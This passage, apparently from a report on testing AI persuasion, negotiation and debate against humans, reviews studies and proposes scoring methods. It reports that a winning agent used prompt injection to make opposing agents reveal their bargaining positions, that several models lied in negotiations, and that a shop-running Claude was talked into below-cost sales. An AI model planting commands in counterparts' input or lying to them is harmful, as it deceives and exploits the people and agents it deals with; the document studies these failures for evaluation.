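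*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of Tomaino's result. The same chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories by 5.9 points more when people thought it was human (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). How much people argued back didn't clearly differ, but they saw the supposed human as more neutral. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This would exaggerate the benefit of the human label if suspicious people are also harder to persuade. However, the excluded people started with similar beliefs to those who stayed.

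Believing that their partner is an AI may make people easier to persuade on some topics and harder on others. Someone with a mild preference for morning exercise may not bother to argue with a machine, but may distrust one that contradicts her about vaccines. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask the people being persuaded who they thought their partner was, so they can't tell how much such beliefs contributed to AI's lead.

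### Does disclosure weaken the AI?

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this disclosure makes the AI less persuasive. In the study, 1,500 British adults chatted with a persuasive AI about a policy. The AI moved people by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one, and the researchers could rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

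Even without the label, at least 98 percent of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. The experiment shows that labelling an obvious chatbot makes little difference, but it didn't test what would happen if people believed the chatbot was human, as they might on the telephone.

A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. This cut the effect to 6.3 points, and people reported arguing back more. The warning used by Costello and colleagues had no detectable effect, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a loss of about six points. The results may also differ because the British participants learned that the chatbot had been ordered to conceal something, which sounds worse than an open attempt to persuade.

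### A checklist for explaining a result

An assessor can use the following tests to work out why an AI system beat a group of people.

| Possible cause | What to change | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Give human persuaders the AI's facts, or limit the AI to theirs, at the same length and pace | The lead shrinks |
| Throughput | Vary length and delay separately, with a prompt suited to short messages | The lead shrinks when messages are shorter or slower |
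| Beliefs about the partner | Keep the AI the same, vary whether people think it is human, and ask afterwards what they believed | The effect changes with the belief |
| Sensitivity to the person | Send some messages to the wrong reader | The messages work better on the intended reader |

The results may not add up to the total lead, because the causes overlap. A cap on length also limits how much knowledge the AI can use, so removing either its length advantage or its knowledge advantage might cut a five-point lead by four points.

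The mismatch test is also worth running on human persuaders. Suppose debaters' messages move the intended reader by 8 points and the wrong reader by 4, while the AI's messages move them by 12 and 11. The AI is more persuasive with both readers, but the debaters gain 4 points from knowing whom they are writing to, compared with 1 point for the AI. That ability might matter more in a long negotiation, where an argument that works on most people may not work on the particular opponent.

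## Scoring a negotiation between an AI and a person

A persuasion trial measures how much one person changes their mind. In a negotiation, both sides can change position and either can leave, so how well a side did depends on what it would have had without a deal. A seller who gets £460 for a piano may have done well or badly, depending on what other buyers would have paid.

### Scoring a price

Suppose a dealer has offered a seller £400 for her piano, and a private buyer comes to look at it. The dealer's offer is the seller's BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), which she can accept if her talks with the buyer fail. The buyer's BATNA is a similar piano in a shop for £500.

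A party's reservation price is the price at which it is indifferent between the deal and walking away. Here the seller's is £400 and the buyer's is £500. The reservation price follows from the BATNA but needn't be the same number. If the buyer wanted the piano delivered and delivery cost the seller £20, she would need £420 from him to match the dealer's offer.

The prices between £400 and £500 make up the bargaining zone, where both sides do better than they would by walking away. To score a deal inside it, the assessor calculates

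surplus = value of the deal to one side − value of that side's BATNA

pie = one side's surplus + the other side's surplus

pie share = one side's surplus / pie

At £460, the seller's surplus is £60 and the buyer's is £40, so the pie is £100 and the seller's share is 60 percent. A different price would change the shares but not the pie. If the shop's price had been £470, the same £460 would have given the seller £60 out of £70, or 86 percent.

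Calculating pie shares requires both sides' reservation prices. In an experiment, the assessor sets these through private instructions. A real buyer has good reason to keep his reservation price secret, so pie shares from real negotiations are usually guesses.

Sometimes there is no bargaining zone. If the shop were asking £380, the seller would do best to let the buyer go, because selling to him at that price would lose her £20.

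When talks fail, both sides get a surplus of zero, and the assessor should include those zeros in the average. Suppose two AI systems negotiate over a total surplus of £100 in each negotiation. The first takes 60 percent when it gets a deal but drives away three counterparts in ten, so it averages £42. The second takes half but reaches a deal 95 percent of the time, so it averages £47.50. Ranking them only by their share of the surplus in completed deals would wrongly put the first system ahead.

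### Scoring several issues

When a negotiation covers more than one issue, the negotiators can also change the total value they divide. Suppose an employer and a job candidate have to settle where she will work and when she will start. Working from home is worth 60 points to her and a late start is worth 20. The employer cares more about the date, so an early start is worth 60 points to it and having her in the office is worth 20. Neither gets any points without a deal.

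They could split both issues, with half the week at home and a start date in the middle. Each side then gets 30 + 10 = 40 points, for a total of 80. Or they could trade, so that she works from home and starts early. Each side then gets 60 points, for a total of 120.

Each side gets 50 percent in both deals, so the share doesn't show that the compromise wasted a third of the possible value. The assessor also needs to divide the pie by the largest pie available, which here gives 80 / 120, or 67 percent. A candidate who bargained hard and took 60 percent of the smaller pie would have 48 points, fewer than the 60 she would get from an even split of the larger one.

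### Students and models negotiating with their own kind

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first published in February, adapts six exercises from business-school negotiation courses for language models. The two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds. Each has private instructions stating its best alternative to a deal (BATNA) and what every possible term is worth to it. Software converts the final contract into a score, so the economic result doesn't depend on a judge.

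One exercise has no bargaining zone, because the buyer of a site insists on complete freedom to change its use and the seller will sell only if the current use continues. Of 232 models that ran reliably, 83 failed to walk away at least once in six attempts. Zhu and colleagues excluded those models. After making further checks and adding some newer models, they tested 13.

The researchers first measured how much value two students, or two copies of the same model, created together. Twenty-three pairs of students at the end of a negotiation course played a recruiter and a candidate discussing terms such as salary, start date and location. Each model then played both roles against a copy of itself 20 times. The table gives the average value created as a fraction of the maximum possible. For the models, it counts only completed deals.

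| Negotiators | Fraction of the possible pie | Deals in 20 attempts | Compared with students |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 19 | Higher |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 20 | Higher |
| Grok 4 | 0.943 | 18 | Higher |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 19 | No clear difference |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.902 | 16 | No clear difference |
| Students (23 pairs) | 0.874 | | |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 19 | No clear difference |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 | 18 | No clear difference |
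| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.822 | 19 | Lower |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.814 | 16 | Lower |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 18 | Lower |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 19 | Lower |
| o4-mini | 0.780 | 19 | Lower |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 20 | Lower |

When Zhu and colleagues added scaffolding, none of the models was significantly worse than the students.

If failed talks count as zero, Grok 4's average falls from 0.943 to 0.849, which is below the students' average, and Grok 3 Mini's falls to 0.722. The students' average would also fall if any of their pairs had failed to agree. Some of the models' failures may be reporting errors, because a deal counted only if both sides reported exactly the same terms at the end.

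A high score in this exercise shows that two copies of a model work well together. The copies may share habits that make each other's hints easy to understand, so GPT-5 might create less value with a person than with another copy of itself.

### Ranking negotiators by their shares

Zhu and colleagues compared models by having each one negotiate with every other model over a contractor's quote, a job offer, and a licence for an invention, in three separate exercises. Each model played both roles six times against each opponent.

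A chess-style rating would count each negotiation as a win or a loss, which treats 51 percent of the pie the same as 95 percent. The ranking model in *PieArena* uses the share itself:

expected share of A = logistic(skill of A − skill of B + speaking order + role)

The logistic function, which Frey and Osborne also used, turns zero into an even split. The last two terms correct for any advantage from speaking first or having the easier role. Actual shares vary around the expected share following a beta distribution, a flexible curve confined to values between 0 and 1, and the amount of variation can differ between exercises. A computer then finds the skills and corrections that make all the observed shares most probable. The calculation uses every negotiation at once, so their order doesn't affect the result, as it would in some chess rating systems.

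Skill scores are meaningful only relative to one another, so the researchers set Gemini 2.5 Flash at zero. Without scaffolding, GPT-5 came first at 0.22 and ERNIE 4.5 last at −0.36. That 0.58 difference means GPT-5 should get about 64 percent of the pie when the two meet on equal terms. When Zhu and colleagues tested the ranking model on negotiations they had held back, its predictions were off by about 14 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for a chess-style rating. The method is therefore better at ranking AI models than at predicting a particular deal.

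The overall ranking also doesn't show how much results differed between tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the two exercises with several issues and eleventh in the one about price. It also came first in the job-offer exercise alone, even though two copies of it had created only 80 percent of the possible value in the students' similar exercise. It seems to have been good at claiming value from other models but worse at creating value with a copy of itself.

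People don't appear in this ranking. They negotiated with only one model, GPT-5, which dates from August 2025.

### Students against GPT-5

In the price exercise, each student sold a small property to GPT-5, and the pie was always $200,000. In the 68 negotiations that Zhu and colleagues analysed, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the pie and the students took 39.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 35.5 to 44.2). GPT-5's lead was statistically significant both with and without scaffolding.

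But the students always played the seller, and buying may be easier in this exercise. In the other price exercise, the ranking model's role correction implies that when two equally skilled models negotiate without scaffolding, one role gets about 62 percent, which is as large a share as GPT-5 got against the students.

The study also had no student buyers, so it can't measure the social-skill gap for this task. If students buying from other students had taken 60 percent as well, the gap would be zero. Adding that group would improve the design most. Swapping the roles in half of the negotiations would also help, because an even split would then be a fair benchmark.

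The main analysis covers 68 completed deals. Of 89 negotiations, seven ended without a deal, and Zhu and colleagues drew the 68 at random from the other 82 to balance who spoke first and whether GPT-5 had scaffolding. Leaving out the failures doesn't change how GPT-5 and the students compare, because both got nothing from them, but it would matter in a comparison with human buyers. If the failures are counted as zero, GPT-5 averaged about $111,000 per attempt, so a human buyer who always reached a deal could match it with 55.5 percent of the pie.

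The students may also have had too strong an incentive to agree. They received course credit and individual feedback, and had to write about their own performance, but the $200 lottery prize was for completing a deal, whatever the price. Zhu and colleagues defend their incentives by citing a 1999 review of 74 experiments, which found that payment made little difference to average behaviour in bargaining. Even so, it would be better to pay each student a share of the surplus.

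The hiring exercise covers seven issues and has a stronger design. Zhu and colleagues randomly assigned students to play the recruiter or the candidate, and just beforehand taught them how to trade across issues. The students negotiated against GPT-5, which had scaffolding. In the 40 deals analysed, the students took 53.8 percent of the value being divided (95 percent confidence interval 44.5 to 62.9), which was not significantly different from GPT-5's 46.2 percent. The exercise was a take-home assignment, so some students could have asked a chatbot for help.

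This result is compatible with a modest advantage for GPT-5 or a large one for the students. Zhu and colleagues interpret it only as "no evidence of a medium-or-larger difference", and a medium difference in this exercise is very big. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.465 standard deviations, which their figures imply is about 14,000 points out of an average pie of 51,000, or a split of roughly 64 to 36. If one side had really been ahead by 60 to 40, as GPT-5 was in the price exercise, the study would have failed to detect it nearly half the time.

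The students also knew they were negotiating with an AI, which may have changed how they behaved. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,552 people played classic economic games and showed less trust, cooperation and fairness when they recognised their opponent as a language model. A student who trusts the other side less may reveal less about her priorities, which makes good trades harder to find. She might also feel less guilty about demanding a high price. If companies disclose that their negotiators are AIs, these reactions belong in the test, but the score then reflects the AI's reputation as well as its skill.

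### How much students tell us about professionals

Zhu and colleagues argue that their students are a reasonable substitute for working negotiators. They cite a 2011 study by Herbst and Schwarz, in which students with some training did better than untrained ones and professionals did not significantly outperform the trained students, though that doesn't show the two groups were equally skilled. Such exercises also give every participant a page of instructions stating what each term is worth. Much of a professional buyer's value may come from knowing which supplier has spare capacity this month, and the exercise gives her no way to use that knowledge.

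In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot built on ChatGPT play a company's buyer in three experiments. Business students played the supplier in two of them, and professional negotiators in the third. When the researchers told the chatbot to compete rather than collaborate, it got larger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner.

These experiments compare two styles of chatbot, so they don't show whether a human buyer would have got a better price. Researchers could test this by adding a group of professional buyers who negotiate with the same kind of supplier under the same instructions. There is much less evidence comparing AI with working negotiators than with trained students.

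### Equal earnings from different behaviour

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* found that GPT-4o earned about as much as people, but the scores didn't show that they bargained differently. Crystal Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1. On each turn, one player offered chips of one colour for chips of another, and the others accepted or refused. Players couldn't write to each other, so the game tested making and judging offers rather than conversation. People kept what they gained in one of their two games, chosen at random.

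The researchers then gave groups of three AI agents the same chips and values. They scored each group's total gain as a percentage of the largest total gain that would leave nobody worse off. In the version with three colours, groups of people scored 59 percent and groups of GPT-4o agents 62 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than both. A program written for the game did best. It estimated the other players' values from what they accepted and refused.

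People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The models often offered more, sometimes five for one, and proposed trades that would lose them money more often than people did. A group total doesn't penalise this, because whatever one player gives away another receives. Suppose both players value green chips at 50 cents, but the agent values red chips at 30 cents and the other player values them at 90. If the agent trades five red chips for one green, it loses $1 and the other player gains $4, so the group's score rises by $3.

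The models also tended to commit their chips early, which left them unable to accept better offers later. People and models never played each other, so the study can't show how much a person could have exploited the models.

The two models date from the first half of 2024, so their generosity is probably a poor guide to current systems. GPT-5 wasn't generous to the students selling property, although that task was different and GPT-5 was always the buyer. An assessor should still record each party's own surplus as well as the group's, and let people and AI systems negotiate with each other.

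### Giving feelings a separate score

The piano's buyer may be pleased with his £40 saving, or convinced that the seller cheated him. Negotiation researchers call such feelings subjective value. In 2006, Jared Curhan and colleagues published the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire that measures how negotiators feel about the terms, themselves (whether they lost face, for example), the fairness of the process, and the relationship with the other side.

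These feelings need their own score because a negotiator can get a better deal financially and leave the other side feeling worse. In the procurement experiments by Herold and colleagues, the competitive chatbot got the better price, but suppliers trusted the collaborative one more, were more satisfied with the outcome and were keener to deal with it again.

People can also get a worse deal without realizing it. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic set up a marketplace in its San Francisco office where agents running on its Claude models bought and sold things for employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 employees took part for a week in December 2025, and that those with weaker agents got worse prices without noticing. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that, on a seven-point scale of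 fairness, deals by the stronger model, Opus, averaged 4.05 and deals by the weaker one, Haiku, 4.06. An assessor who relied on how participants felt would have concluded that the two models were equally good.

Scoring the money and the feelings separately, rather than combining them in a single number, lets each company choose weights that suit its situation. Suppose a tough chatbot saves a company £5,000 on a contract but makes the supplier 20 percentage points more likely to leave next year. If finding a new supplier costs £40,000, the expected loss is £8,000 and the toughness was a mistake. If it costs £10,000, the expected loss is only £2,000, which is less than the saving.

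The ratings should come from the people who took part. The reputation scores in *PieArena* come from a language model that reads the transcript. They agree fairly well with human readers' scores, but readers don't have to live with the deal. Ratings by AI counterparts are an even weaker substitute. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large competition between AI negotiators. According to the summary in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, agents with a warm persona reached more agreements and left their AI counterparts more satisfied, while dominant agents claimed more value. Vaccaro and Curhan suggest giving an agent one fixed persona and having it negotiate with both people and AI agents, to find out whether its warmth earns as much trust from people as from AI agents.

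In a trial that compares AI with human negotiators, the same kind of people should negotiate with each and fill in the inventory afterwards. The assessor can also check their answers against their behaviour by announcing a second negotiation and letting each person choose between the same negotiator and a stranger. A supplier who rates the relationship with the AI highly but then picks the stranger was probably being polite in the inventory.

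## Finding out why an AI negotiator wins or loses

A seller's agent that gets only a third of the gains from a deal may have misread the buyer, miscalculated its own profit, given in to pressure or followed a bad instruction. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the final price doesn't show which one occurred. To find out, an assessor can give the agent information it lacked, script its opponent's moves, or examine the negotiation one offer at a time.

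### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents bargain better when they know the other side's priorities. Two agents, both running Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery date and warranty. Random private weights determined how much each term mattered to each side. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. They scored each side's result from 0 (its worst feasible contract) to 1 (its ideal one).

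Giving only the seller a list of the buyer's preferences helped the buyer, even though a seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a particular model of car should be able to charge more for it. The buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the data make a gain very unlikely. A replication with DeepSeek-R1 also found that the list helped the buyer and not the seller.

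These averages appear to cover only completed deals. When the seller had the list, 22 percent of negotiations failed, compared with 13 percent when nobody had it. If failures count as zero, the buyer's gain disappears and the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

The agents did take note of the list. Another language model extracted their beliefs about the other side from their written reasoning. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers scored above 0.7 out of 1 for identifying the seller's top five priorities and which way the seller wanted each term to move. These buyers had been given the answers, so their scores show that they kept the information in mind, not that they could work out what a counterpart wanted. Agents without the list also did better than chance, so they inferred something from the conversation.

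### Scoring each offer

To see where the knowledge went to waste, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one, using two measures:

concession = sum of the changes in the direction the agent thinks the other side wants

own gain = average change on the agent's own top priorities, counted as positive when it helps the agent

Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1, and the seller's top priorities are price, down payment and delivery date. The seller believes the buyer wants a lower price and cuts it by 0.2, which is a concession of 0.2. If only the price changes, the seller's own gain is −0.2 / 3, or about −0.07. If the offer also raises the down payment by 0.5, the seller's own gain is (−0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.1, because the seller has asked for something in return.

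In offers that contained a concession, the agents' own gain was usually near zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

This measure penalizes ordinary haggling. A seller may cut the price and wait for the buyer to offer a larger down payment in return, which is a fair exchange even though the seller's gain on that turn is negative. The final contracts are better evidence. When sellers gave up their preferred model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price when buyers gave up theirs, so sellers got no compensation for conceding.

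The agents may have given so much away partly because they were told that making a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth having. Walking away was worth no more than the worst feasible contract, so nearly every offer qualified. An assessor could rerun the experiment with a decent outside offer for each side to see whether the agents still give so much away.

The opening price also seemed to matter more than it should. In 123 sales of a sedan, the final price was closely related to the first price proposed, but only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. This is consistent with anchoring, but the same circumstances could produce both a high opening price and a high final price. Setting the first offer at random would distinguish between these explanations. People are prone to anchoring too, so the test needs a human group before anyone can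 call this an AI weakness.

Cosentino and colleagues then made agents write a plan before each offer, stating what they would give and ask for in return. This did not make deals more efficient. In one negotiation, two consecutive offers were each sensible alone, but the second undid the first. The buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

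### An opponent with known rules

When both negotiators are language models, either may be responsible for a bad result. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced one of them with a program. Before each price negotiation, the program draws a reservation price, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed rules then determine the probability that it accepts an offer or walks away, and how it makes counteroffers. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but can't change them. All 13 models tested faced the same 1,800 negotiations.

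Because the rules are known, a computer can work out a strong reference strategy against this opponent. The researchers compared it with each model's results under three conditions. The model negotiated normally, then with the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits, and then with the traits themselves. The gap between the model and the reference strategy has three parts:

gap = (score with probabilities − normal score) + (score with traits − score with probabilities) + (reference score − score with traits)

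The first part of the gap comes from poor inferences, the second from uncertainty about the traits, and the third from acting badly even when the traits are known. For Claude Opus 4.6, the three parts were 18, 53 and 29 percent of the gap. For GPT-4o mini, the third part was 98 percent, so teaching it to read opponents better would hardly help. For Claude Opus 4.7, the first part was 1 percent and the second 130 percent. The third was about −31 percent because Opus 4.7 did better than the reference strategy once the traits were known.

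If a model gains little from correct probabilities in the first part, its own guesses may already have been good, or it may be unable to use probabilities.

Deal rates were a poor guide to how well a model negotiated. Every model except GPT-4o mini reached agreement in more than 90 percent of negotiations where a deal was possible. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro agreed most often (99.9 percent) but got only 52 percent of the surplus, compared with 69 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A simple rule that moved 30 percent of the way towards its own limit with each offer got 39 percent, twice as much as GPT-4o mini.

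### A rational benchmark

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a solution from game theory, using 9,840 negotiations. In each one, a buyer and a supplier negotiate a quantity of goods and a total payment, but only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's and both sides learn what they can from the offers.

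When models negotiated with copies of themselves, they reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and achieved 95.4 percent of the possible value. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while the equilibrium benchmark takes 1.25, and payoffs shrank every round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a deal in round three is worth 81 percent (0.9²) of the same deal in round one. After discounting, the models kept 66 percent of the possible value, compared with 96 percent for the benchmark. Much of that loss depends on discount factors the researchers chose, and a round between two AI agents takes only seconds, so the result is weak evidence of how much a company would lose.

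Contracts that lose money are a more practical problem. One side accepted an expected loss in 36 percent of GPT-4o mini's negotiations and 20 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's, despite instructions to reject such deals. The three flagship models never did this against copies of themselves. In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. A separate program that checks the expected profit before signing would catch these errors whatever their cause.

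The study also shows how playing against a copy can mislead. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the buyer got 91 percent of the surplus, but much of that success came from facing a weak seller. Qwen3-Max got only 61 percent when buying from Gemini 3 Pro, and it kept only 27 percent when selling to the OpenAI and Google flagships.

### Do better models bargain better?

*LLM Rationalis?* concluded in 2025 that models fixate on extreme prices, ignore bargaining power and don't negotiate better as they become more capable. In its main test, any house price between $225,000 and $235,000 would benefit both sides. People typically settled at $230,000, while two of the four models settled at $225,000, the least the seller could accept. When the instructions made one side desperate or gave it other options, prices mostly did not move as expected.

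Some of the extreme anchoring may come from the models following their instructions. The published instructions for the tests of bargaining power gave buyers a target of $225,000, which is where most of the models' offers as buyers were anchored. Starting low is also a normal way to buy a house. The paper's "anchor" is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes it both as the opening offer and as the centre of a curve fitted to all the offers.

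Using a better model does help, contrary to an earlier claim based on four small OpenAI models negotiating with copies of themselves. Against the program in TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o mini got 19 percent of the surplus and GPT-5.5 got 61 percent. Liang and Xu found that flagship models achieved 98.9 percent of the possible value and the weakest tier 91.0 percent. But a newer model isn't always better, since Claude Opus 4.7 got slightly less than Opus 4.6 in TERMS-Bench.

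Later evidence partly supports the finding about bargaining power. In Liang and Xu's equilibrium, a buyer gets about 13 percent of the surplus when delay hurts the buyer much more than it hurts the seller, and 91 percent when the reverse is true. When flagship models from different companies negotiated, buyers got 46 and 81 percent in those two cases. The models responded to bargaining power in the right direction, but much less than the theory predicts.

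### Lies, arithmetic and reputation

The PieArena benchmark also measured lying, using AI judges that Zhu and colleagues checked against human annotations. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of 40 percent, GPT-5.2 34 percent and Grok 4 11 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23 percent in exercises with several issues and 50 percent when only the price was open. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price leaves more room for claims nobody can check, such as a rival quote.

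Models that lied more than their opponents got a slightly larger share of the value being negotiated, and those with a better reputation got a slightly smaller one, with a change of about two percentage points per standard deviation of difference in each case. These are correlations, and the reputation scores come from AI judges too. An assessor could test whether lying increases a model's share by forbidding it in a random half of the negotiations.

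The models' accuracy at arithmetic varied far more. GPT-5.2's calculations were always correct, while Grok 3's were correct 15 percent of the time and GPT-4.1's only 5 percent. Yet two copies of Grok 3 created about as much value as pairs of students, so poor arithmetic doesn't always lead to a bad deal.

Zhu and colleagues gave models scaffolding with one component to track what each side wanted and another to plan the next round. When two copies of Grok 3 negotiated with each other, the scaffolding raised the value they created together by 11 points, to 96 percent of the maximum. For Claude Opus 4.5, it rose by 10 points, to 90 percent. GPT-5, which already led without scaffolding, didn't clearly improve. But scaffolding made some models worse at arithmetic. In exercises with several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80 to 57 percent, perhaps because it had more text to keep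 track of.

By contrast, Cosentino and colleagues' trading plan failed. Keeping a record of the whole negotiation may help more than planning one exchange at a time, but the studies also used different models and exercises.

### Warm and dominant agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini. The paper's first version analysed about 120,000 negotiations. Another model rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents did better because they reached agreement more often. In negotiations over several issues, they earned more than other agents across all negotiations, but less when only completed deals were counted. Dominant agents were better at claiming value but created less of it with their opponents.

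An assessor who sees a warm agent earning little per deal should check how many deals it would lose by being tougher. The competition results don't show this for a particular agent, because people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. To isolate the effect of style, the assessor could give the same agent warm and dominant versions of otherwise identical instructions.

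The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, a trick that would not work on people. It put commands in its messages that got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions. Its opponents' satisfaction was among the lowest 4 percent. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the study, told MIT Sloan that AI agents can prepare more thoroughly than people but are easily tricked into disclosing private information. A high score against other agents may therefore reflect their weak security rather than the winner's bargaining skill.

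### Talking an agent into bad terms

An agent that bargains well may still give in to a persistent customer. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small business from its office. Employees haggled with it in chat messages and talked it into discounts and free goods. It also sold some items below cost. Later, newer models, better tools and stricter procedures made the shop much less likely to lose money, but people could still talk it into bad decisions. The employees enjoyed testing it, and no human shopkeeper faced the same customers, so the project shows a weakness in Claude but doesn't measure how it compares with a human.

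TERMS-Bench provides more controlled evidence, though its opponent is a program. All 13 models got 1 to 6 percentage points less of the surplus when the opponent's wording revealed its stance than when it didn't. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly wording led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them erratic. The loss was smaller for all 11 models they retested with prices of real products.

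The same models almost never broke their price limits. Each took part in 600 negotiations where no price could suit both sides, and only one model ever agreed to a deal, once. Refusing a price below the limit is evidently easier than holding out for a good price above it.

A proper test would put AI and human shopkeepers in charge of identical shops with the same price limits. Half the customers, chosen at random, would shop normally, and the other half would earn a bonus for every pound they got off the price. Suppose normal customers get 2 percent off from either kind of shopkeeper, while customers with a bonus get 20 percent off from the AI and 8 percent from the humans. Pressure from customers then raises the AI's discount by 18 percentage points and the humans' by 6, so the AI is 12 points worse at resisting it. Some customers should return several times, since they may learn which tactics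 work.

### When owners don't notice

Anthropic ran four versions of Project Deal, its office marketplace. Goods changed hands only in the version that produced the 186 deals, where every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The other three were simulated, and in two of them each employee had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and bought the same item for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku.

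Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed marketplace and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This is not significantly different from an even split, but with so few people, the true share who prefer Opus could be from about 40 to nearly 80 percent. So the evidence that Haiku got people worse prices is stronger than the evidence that they couldn't tell. A difference of $2 or $3 is also hard to spot without knowing what another agent would have got.

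Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices those sellers had set. Someone unhappy with an agent's results may do better to switch models than to tell the agent to be tougher.

### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows the other side's priorities but gets no better terms | It concedes without asking for anything in return | Reveal the priorities to a random half of agents and compare final terms and failed talks |
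| The final price stays close to the first offer | Anchoring | Set the first offer at random, for people as well as AI |
| It nearly always reaches a deal but gets a small share | It is too eager to agree, or its instructions are | Give it a good outside offer and remove any instruction to reach a deal |
| It signs contracts that lose money | Poor arithmetic, or failure to apply its limit | Have it calculate the profit on fixed offers, then decide whether to accept them |
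| It does well only against copies of itself | The copy is weak in the opposite role | Test both roles against several models and people |
| Its results change with the other side's tone | It reacts to friendliness or pressure | Keep the offers the same and vary only the wording |
| Persistent customers get large discounts | It resists influence poorly | Pay some customers to push for discounts, and compare with human shopkeepers |
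| Its owner is satisfied despite poor prices | The owner has nothing to compare them with | Have two agents sell the same item in parallel and show the owner both prices |

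## Testing courtroom and debate advocacy

If the injured cyclist and the van owner's insurer can't settle, her claim goes to trial, and her lawyer has to persuade a third party. He sends the judge a written argument, then answers the judge's questions at the hearing with only a few seconds to think. He cross-examines the van driver, and in an American court he may also address a jury. Throughout, he chooses what not to say. Asking why the driver didn't brake sooner, for example, may bring out the insurer's best point, that the bicycle had no lights on.

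Researchers have studied written legal work and answers to judges far more than cross-examination or speeches to juries. The closest comparison between a model and skilled human advocates comes from competitive debating.

### Debating contests

In an Oxford-style debate, two sides argue for and against a motion and the audience decides who won. IBM's Project Debater, an early system for such contests, gave speeches in a shortened format to lay audiences. In February 2019 it argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, and the audience moved towards Natarajan's side.

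In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five raters judged an anonymised version. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and ranked 6th of the 21 contestants by average score.

That win rate corresponds to 256 of the 500 individual verdicts. The five verdicts on each debate aren't independent, so in the worst case the true rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 61 percent. The ranking is even less certain, because each person averaged only about five debates.

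Raters generally gave the model higher marks than people for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same marks for evidence, originality and how convincing it was. The raters' own opinions tended to shift towards whichever side they had declared the winner. The winners may have persuaded them, or they may have adjusted their opinions to fit their verdict. A current model would probably win more often, since newer models were more persuasive than championship debaters in conversations with members of the public.

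Debating still differs considerably from arguing a case at trial. A debater can bring in any fact she likes, while a trial lawyer has to work from the evidence in the case. The debater also has no witnesses to question, and nobody interrupts her to ask about the record.

### Written argument

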